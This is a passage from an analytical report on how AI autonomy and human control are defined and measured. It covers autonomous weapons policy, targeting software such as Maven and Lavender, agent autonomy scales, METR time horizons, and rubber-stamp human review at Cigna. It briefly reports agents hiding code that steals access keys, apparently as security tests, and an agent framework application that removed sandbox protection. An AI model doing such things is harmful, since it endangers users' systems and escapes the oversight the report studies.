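| Missile homing on an aircraft that the pilot selected | No | No | No | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure mine | No, mines are exempt | Probably not | Arguably | No |

The word "identify" in the UN draft might exclude mines. A mine explodes under anything heavy enough, so it arguably doesn't identify its victim. The ICRC's definition is closer to covering mines because a certain weight on a sensor is a very simple target profile.

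Some homing missiles are harder to classify because they lock on only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if tactics maximize the chance that the target a person selected is the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on. If a different ship sails into view, the missile might hit it even though nobody selected it. That looks more like an error in carrying out a human choice than a choice by the missile. The same missile fired into a crowded strait would be much more like a Harpy.

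### Judgement and control

The US directive requires even autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Governments disagree over these similar phrases because each implies something different about when a person has to be involved.

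Horowitz explains the American phrase with an imaginary missile that uses AI to find enemy aircraft where communications are jammed. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can override it afterwards. He thinks this satisfies the directive, because accountable people made an informed decision before the launch. But like the manager who approved the refund agent, those people left the particular choice open, in this case which aircraft to hit.

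According to Horowitz, the US government rejects "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies more supervision than many existing weapons get, including guided missiles and ordinary bombs. This objection is only partly convincing. Nobody steers an unguided bomb after its release, but the bomb cannot select a different target. A supporter of human control could therefore accept the bomb and still object to a missile that selects its own target.

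One weakness of the American phrase is that nobody has said how much judgement is appropriate. Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the UN described the vagueness as deliberate, since the right level depends on the situation. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would need much more oversight than a missile aimed at aircraft, because a tank meets a greater variety of targets and circumstances. That is reasonable, but two reviewers who agreed with it could still disagree about whether a particular tank had enough oversight.

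The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make the campaigners' phrase more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

1. **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
2. **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

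In the tank formation example, the commander wants to destroy the tanks because their crews are fighting. If a crew climbs out and surrenders, that reason disappears, and a swarm with adequate tracking would call off the strike. Drones that can recognise tanks but not surrenders fail the condition, however accurately they aim. Like Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents, the test involves changing the facts and seeing whether the system behaves differently. A military could run it on a test range by having some crews surrender.

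Tracing fails if the commander does not know how the swarm behaves when tanks scatter, and the engineers who do know were unaware that anyone would use it this way. Each has part of the necessary understanding, but the condition requires one person to have enough of it. An auditor could look for evidence of this understanding in training records and test reports, and could ask the commander to predict what the swarm would do.

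Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. Approval by a person who lacks useful information does not guarantee control, because the system may still not respond to the reasons that matter. This makes the account more valid than checking for a human in the loop, but less reliable, because assessors will often disagree about which moral reasons are relevant and how well the system must respond to them.

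The UN's December draft combined the two sides' vocabulary by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It was more useful on practical measures, recommending that states limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a system can undertake autonomously. States should also ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. For the swarm, the limits might be a two-kilometre square, 30 minutes and ten strikes. An inspector can check limits like these, and they cap the damage if someone's judgement was bad, although they don't show that anyone exercised good judgement.

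The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group kept the requirement for human control and judgement but removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Those properties are much of what an investigator would need to show that a person understood what a weapon would do.

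Governments also left themselves room to interpret what remained. Turkey put on record that the references to control and judgement do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said at a later meeting to prepare for the treaty's review conference that states should decide the specific forms of control themselves.

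### Software that proposes targets

All these definitions require a weapon to examine. But software can combine satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages, then suggest targets before anyone chooses a weapon.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that commands weapons as part of the weapon. Its proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one. Software that directs hundreds of drones may make the most important choices, with each drone only flying where it is sent.

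The argument holds for software that orders strikes by itself. The US directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems, so the Pentagon could treat the drones as weapons and their command software as something else. The UN draft covers this case better because a "functionally integrated combination" can include both the drones and the software that commands them from a distant server.

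But CSIS goes further and says that the directive would then cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That is far wider than CSIS's own definition. Software that schedules ammunition deliveries can lead to a kill, but it falls outside the definition because it does not select targets. Software that only proposes targets also falls outside it, because a person still has to intervene before anyone fires.

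Current Pentagon policy does not count proposing a target as selecting it. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, provided that the operator controls the final selection. The same reasoning would apply to a separate program that prepares a list of targets.

The EU's Court of Justice faced the same difficulty with credit scoring in the SCHUFA case, where it treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a lender draws strongly on it. Suppose a program examines 5,000 buildings and presents 50 to a targeting officer, who approves 48. If the reviews were genuine, the officer made 48 decisions to strike. But the program alone selected which 50 buildings the officer would consider.

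Whether the officer's approvals were more than a formality depends on what the officer could see, how long each review took, and whether the officer would have chosen the same buildings without the list. As with the lender's refusals, the approval rate alone can't show this.

The US military already uses such software on a large scale. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting software, a formal long-term programme. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began on 28 February. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

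The cause of that strike is still disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

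These facts do not establish that an AI system chose the school. If an old database listed the building as a military site, a person using it without AI could have made the same mistake. If the software ranked the building highly despite newer evidence that it was a school, the software contributed much more. If someone warned that it was a school and an officer went ahead anyway, the most important decision was the officer's. To distinguish these cases, investigators would need to know who or what first proposed the building, what the reviewers saw and what happened to any warnings. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision is compatible with all three cases.

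### Two unfinished revisions

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the US directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

The memorandum assigns responsibility for AI without defining an autonomous weapon. Commanders, directors and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that the use of AI respects civil liberties and privacy law. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A commander therefore has to answer to superiors whether or not the Pentagon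 classifies a weapon as autonomous. This arrangement gives people outside the military, such as the families of those killed, no forum of their own.

The UN process has also stalled. Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including a majority of the convention's parties (70). But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

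Its review conference met in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over five days, supporters dropped one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still rejected the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

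The conference left open whether that instrument will be legally binding. Work on it can continue, but Russia and the United States can each veto making it a binding protocol. For now, each government decides for itself when a weapon has selected its own target, subject to the law of war, which applies to every weapon.

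## How agent evaluations measure autonomy and planning horizon

Researchers who evaluate AI agents usually treat autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas weapons policy mostly sorts systems into classes. They have rated autonomy by the role an agent leaves to its user, by the agent's code, and by what agents do after companies deploy them. An agent can score high on one scale and low on another.

### The user's role

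Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role. To show that the level doesn't depend on ability, they describe one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request for a research report at each level:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the research and does most of it, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises an article on request.
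- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent share out the work, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks the user for preferences and advice. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants approval for a consequential action.
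- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what an agent can do. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision is highly autonomous, but it can't do much harm if a calculator is its only tool. An agent with access to a company's whole computer system may be much less autonomous if it keeps stopping to ask.

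The scale is awkward to apply to the refund agent because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in this case is the customer. If the agent asked the customer to approve the refund before paying it, the agent would look like a level 4 agent even though nobody at the retailer took part in the decision. An auditor interested in accountability should instead rate the role of someone with authority over the retailer's money.

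The levels also describe what the designer intended, so someone has to check how the agent behaves. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the assessor sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches the mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise, a person helps, at first only by giving approvals, then by offering advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on the help it needed.

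This procedure partly measures competence. An agent that never asks for help and usually gets things wrong would fail the unassisted round and be rated as having low autonomy, although in practice it acts alone. This agent is among the most worrying for assigning responsibility, and an assessor would learn more by recording whether it stops, asks for help or carries on when it runs into trouble.

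Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to a particular combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. This is sensible because giving the refund agent a new tool for closing accounts would change which actions it can take without anyone's approval, even if the model stayed the same.

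### The agent's code

An assessor can also read the software that connects a language model to its tools and to people. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score this code without running the agent, which is cheaper than a live test and can't cause an accident. They score two attributes that affect the agent's impact (actions and environment) and three that affect human oversight:

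| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Pre-set tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Sealed off, with limits on internet access, memory or computing power | Sealed off from the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, but with a limit | No set end |
| Human in the loop | Always consults a person | Consults a person about when to stop | Never consults a person |
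| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

In a pilot, three researchers scored ten applications for autonomy. The applications were built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, and the researchers could determine much of each score from its settings. One setting controls whether an agent asks for human input always, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Another limits how many automatic replies the agent can give in a row.

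Eight of the ten applications could run any code, and seven operated in an unprotected environment. Seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning the agents never consulted the user. Observability scores were split evenly between the lower and middle levels.

The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But kappa varied by attribute, from 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement and 0.60 for environment to 0.47 for observability and only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so its settings don't fully show what an agent can do, which is one of the first things an investigator would want to know after an accident.

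Human involvement has the better figure, but its scores have a validity problem. GraphRAG and Dream Team each had one subagent that dealt with a person, either as a fallback or as the main source of input, while the subagents doing the work ran without one. Yet GraphRAG got the lowest autonomy score for human involvement and Dream Team the highest. Even under the "always" setting, the agent can carry on after a delay if the developer has supplied an automatic reply, so a person who is away may still appear to be involved.

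Action scores can also mislead. A refund agent with a single payment tool would get a middle score, while an agent that can run any code inside a sealed environment would get the highest. But the refund agent could lose the company far more money if its payment tool has no spending limit.

Code inspection is most useful for finding out who chose a particular setting. AutoGen normally runs code in a sealed environment, and most developers in the pilot kept its defaults. One application, Composio, consistently overrode this protection. If an agent built with Composio damaged the machine it was running on, an investigator could see from the code that Composio's developers, not AutoGen's, had removed the protection.

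Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how users and agents interact. A setting shows that the agent will ask questions, but an assessor also needs to know what it asks and whether anyone reads the questions.

### Tool calls in actual use

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at the company looked at what customers' agents were doing. They drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, using the instructions and conversation around it. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores:

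| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, and it could not tell whether anyone executed the trades.

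The high score for routine health checks shows a weakness in the scale, which combines discretion with the absence of human involvement. A low score means that the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and a high one means that it operates independently. An agent that trades for profit and one that runs health checks get nearly the same autonomy score, although the first presumably chooses what to buy and the second may follow a fixed routine, much like the overnight refund script.

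Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% of calls seemed to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a looser standard than a person approving each action. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though this figure depends heavily on how one defines irreversible.

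Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. Claude found some form of it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set harder tasks.

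These figures depend on Claude's judgement. When Anthropic's researchers checked its classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The researchers therefore treat the figures for human involvement as an upper bound. The figures could also be too low, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see. Privacy rules also stopped the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They regard the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements of any one action.

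A more serious limitation is that the researchers saw each call in isolation. An agent may need dozens of calls per task, most of which only read files or look things up. If irreversible calls made up 0.8% of the total and were spread at random, a task with 50 calls would have a chance of 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%, of including at least one. Irreversible calls are not spread so evenly in practice, but a small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. The sample also gives more weight to work that needs many calls, and software engineering alone accounts for nearly half of the sample.

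Anthropic could follow complete sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

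The interruptions may reflect careful supervision, but they are weak evidence of it. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. Auditors would need to know how many of the agent's serious mistakes people caught in time, which the interruption rate doesn't measure.

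Claude also stopped on its own more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). If the user picks one, the user has made that decision, although Claude drew up the options. Only 11% of the stops were to get approval before an action.

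### Four things that people call a planning horizon

People who worry about autonomous agents often say that the danger grows with the agent's planning horizon. They may mean any of four quantities:

- human time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task;
- running time, which is how long the agent works before the person supervising it next gives it any input;
- unreviewed steps, which are the consequential actions that take effect before anyone reviews them;
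- planning depth, which is how far ahead the agent works out what it will do.

These can differ enormously, as three made-up cases show:

| System | Human time | Running time | Unreviewed steps | Planning depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that pays 1,000 refunds overnight | 2 minutes per refund | 8 hours | 1,000 | None |
| Chess program choosing one move | 10 minutes | 5 seconds | 1 | Many moves |
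| Coding agent that needs approval for every command | 1 week | 1 minute | 0 | Hard to tell |

The script's human time is two minutes, not the 33 hours a clerk would need for all 1,000 refunds, because each refund is a separate task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, likewise treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's long tasks are ones that are hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

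Anthropic measured how long turns lasted in Claude Code. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. But a long turn doesn't necessarily involve a difficult task, and the same task takes less time if the model is faster or the agent splits the work among subagents running in parallel.

Planning depth is the hardest of the four to observe. Feng and colleagues describe who is meant to do the long-term planning at each level, from the user at level 1 to the agent at level 5, but not how far ahead the agent plans. An agent might complete a week-long programming task by fixing one error at a time, without any plan beyond the next test. It might also write a detailed plan and then ignore it.

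### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Finding a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster took eight hours. The method has four steps:

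1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.
2. The AI agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
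4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The formula for the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β from the agent's results. If β happens to be 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). An agent with a two-hour horizon would then do as follows:

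| Human time for the task | Calculation in minutes | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 120 / (120 + 30) | 80% |
| 2 hours | 120 / (120 + 120) | 50% |
| 8 hours | 120 / (120 + 480) | 20% |

This agent's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Companies often need a success rate much higher than 80%. On this curve, the 99% horizon would be only about 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

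A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks fell into which group could delegate far more safely than the average suggests.

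The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems struggle with some tasks people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly do others that would take people an extremely long time. The time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

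A long time horizon also does not show that an agent plans well. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and attributed six to poor planning or poor tool choice, seven to faulty reasoning and 16 to giving up too early. A model that only became more persistent could therefore gain a longer time horizon without planning any further ahead.

### Recent time horizons

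In the original study, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and the best models could already do most of its tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

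METR then expanded its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

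The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's earlier results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. A law that imposed duties on any model with a horizon above 40 hours would therefore lead to disputes about which models it covered.

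The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

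METR's older tasks had clear instructions and results that software could check, whereas much office work has neither. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

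A similar gap appears in companies' own data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performed on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's. Faisal puts the two in-house horizons at roughly 16 and nine minutes. Naam's comparison converts scores from a different index into METR's units, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Even if they are several times too high, the gap is too large for a company to assume that a model with a week-long horizon can handle a week of the company's work. The refund agent's job, with its vague complaints and incomplete records, is closer to the messy work in Naam's data than to METR's older tasks.

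### Capability and the authority that people grant

Time horizon measures an agent's capability and, according to METR, not how long the agent can act autonomously. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, and METR tests them without human supervision.

The people who set up an agent decide separately what it may do without asking. Suppose two companies use the same model to clean up their customer records, a job that would take a specialist a day. At each company, the agent makes 300 tool calls, 12 of which permanently delete an account. One of those 12 accounts belongs to an active customer. The first company requires an employee to approve every deletion, while the second has turned on automatic approval.

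The model, the human time and the agent's plan are the same in both companies, but the first has no unreviewed deletions and the second has 12. At the first company, the employee who approved the mistaken deletion has to explain it, provided they actually reviewed it. At the second, nobody approved that deletion, so whoever allowed the agent to delete accounts unchecked has to explain it.

The number of unreviewed steps is therefore the most relevant of the four quantities to responsibility, because it counts the actions that investigators have to trace back to an earlier choice about the agent's permissions. Running time is a poor substitute because an agent can do a great deal of damage in 45 seconds or spend 45 minutes reading documents without changing anything.

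When counting unreviewed actions, an auditor should count effects on people rather than tool calls, because one call can issue 1,000 refunds. A single unreviewed payment of £1 million may also matter more than 1,000 small ones. The count shows where nobody reviewed an action, but not whether the system had a choice. The overnight script, for example, takes many unreviewed steps but has no discretion, so the auditor also has to read the system's instructions.

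None of the three ways of rating autonomy produces this count. AutoGen's cap on automatic replies comes close, but it treats reading a file and making a payment alike. Anthropic could not group the tool calls in its large sample by session. But a company that runs its own agent can record which actions changed something outside the system and whether a person approved each one beforehand.

Anthropic argues that people give agents less autonomy than the models can handle. It contrasts METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasts about 42 minutes, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The contrast is weak evidence because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, and an agent working seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. A better reason to distinguish capability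 from authority is that the longest turns lengthened steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. Users' habits and product design probably account for some of the increase.

An agent's capability still affects blame because it changes what the people in charge should have expected. Suppose the second company had left an agent with a two-hour time horizon alone with its day-long job. On the curve above, the agent would have a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so a manager who knew this had good reason to expect a failure. With a 100-hour horizon on the same kind of work, its predicted chance would be about 93%, and the manager would have a better excuse, though in both cases the manager let the agent delete accounts without asking.

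## Degree of human review as a measure

Counting unreviewed actions helps only if someone really reviewed the rest, meaning that the reviewer would have stopped a bad recommendation. Records rarely show what a reviewer would have done, so auditors instead use what they can observe, such as how long each case took or how often the reviewer overruled the system.

### Seconds per case at Cigna

Whether a human reviewer was present is the easiest thing to check, but it is also the least informative. ProPublica reports that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed off on denials prepared by PxDx, a system that checks each test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without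 opening patients' files. Cigna called this description "incorrect" and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, and Cigna would have needed many more doctors. The time per case is therefore evidence about whoever set the workload as well as the doctors who signed off on the denials. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

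Average review time can mislead, because a doctor who spends two minutes on one claim in 100 and no time on the other 99 also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. The distinction hardly matters when the average is this low, since nearly every claim went unread either way. But an average of one minute could mean a brief look at every file or a long look at a few, so an auditor needs the review time for each case.

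A longer review can still be flawed. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal. Few patients get that far. Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals is poor evidence that the original reviews were sound.

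Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) addresses insurance plans that required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not satisfy that requirement by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also accepted that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the software. At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so nobody has yet proved in court that the doctors worked this way. Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that their claims had never gone through it.

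Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". If it is only a list, the people who wrote the list made the choice, not the software or the doctors who signed in bulk. In 2014 Cigna officials estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. An investigator who looked only at review times would not have discovered that decision.

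### Twenty seconds per target

Some Israeli intelligence officers have described a similar routine with Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to organise information about suspected militants. UPI (2024) quotes one who spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and felt like "a stamp of approval". Another officer, quoted by The Conversation, said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

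According to an extract from the original investigation in Longreads (2024), the 20-second review served to confirm that the target was male. That check would catch a woman selected by mistake, but not a civilian man whom the software had confused with a militant. Because 20 seconds may be ample for catching one kind of error and useless for another, an auditor can learn little from a review time without knowing what the reviewer was checking.

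The Israeli military disputes these accounts. The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cannot select targets. Under IDF rules, an analyst must assess each target independently, an intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Both accounts could be accurate, because the officers spoke anonymously about what they did, while the IDF describes what its procedures require. If the commander studied the evidence carefully, a hurried check earlier would matter less. But three approvals add little more scrutiny than one if the second and third people rely on the first. An investigator would have to time each stage and find out who looked at the underlying intelligence.

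### Information and authority

A reviewer who sees only the system's conclusion has nothing to check it against. Logs can show whether someone opened the underlying documents, but not whether they understood them. More information can also make a reviewer less critical. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model's help raised 46 physicians' accuracy on clinical questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model cited a source that supported its answer, physicians adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time, against 34% without such a source) but resisted wrong advice far less often (35%, against 92%).

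The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already believed the answer may have been generous to its sources, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, an auditor who gives a company credit for showing sources to its reviewers could be rewarding a practice that makes them stop checking.

Authority to overrule an AI system is easy to confirm from job descriptions and software permissions, but it may be hard to use. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed a recruiting director whose team was free to reject its software's recommendations. In practice the team usually followed them, because "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Even a little extra work can discourage people from making corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised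 experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions that carried an AI label. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took more effort. An auditor should compare the work needed to approve a recommendation with the work needed to reject it. If approval needs one click and rejection needs a written justification and a manager's signature, the reviewer has less authority in practice than the permissions suggest.

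### How often the reviewer disagrees

The overrule rate measures how often reviewers use their authority to overrule a system, but a low rate can come from good or bad review. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrules it in 1% of cases. A reviewer who overrules 1% of cases at random has the same rate but catches almost none of the system's errors. A high rate may likewise come from a bad system or from a reviewer who distrusts a good one.

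The rate at which people agree with an AI's recommendations can overstate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses this rate to measure automation bias. But someone who agrees with a correct recommendation after reading the file raises the rate without showing any such bias. Agreement rates are more useful for comparing groups that receive identical recommendations, because any difference must then come from the people or from how they saw the advice.

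A company could make the problem worse by setting a target for overrides. If managers tell loan officers to overrule at least 5% of recommendations to prove that their review is genuine, a busy officer can comply by arbitrarily overruling one in 20.

### An entropy measure of responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a more formal measure. They ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once an observer knows what the machine produced, and they credit that remainder to the human:

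Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is the machine's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z left after learning Y.

Suppose a system recommends accepting half of all applications and rejecting the rest, and a clerk overrides 2% of each kind of recommendation.

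1. Half the applications still end in acceptance, so H(Z) = 1.
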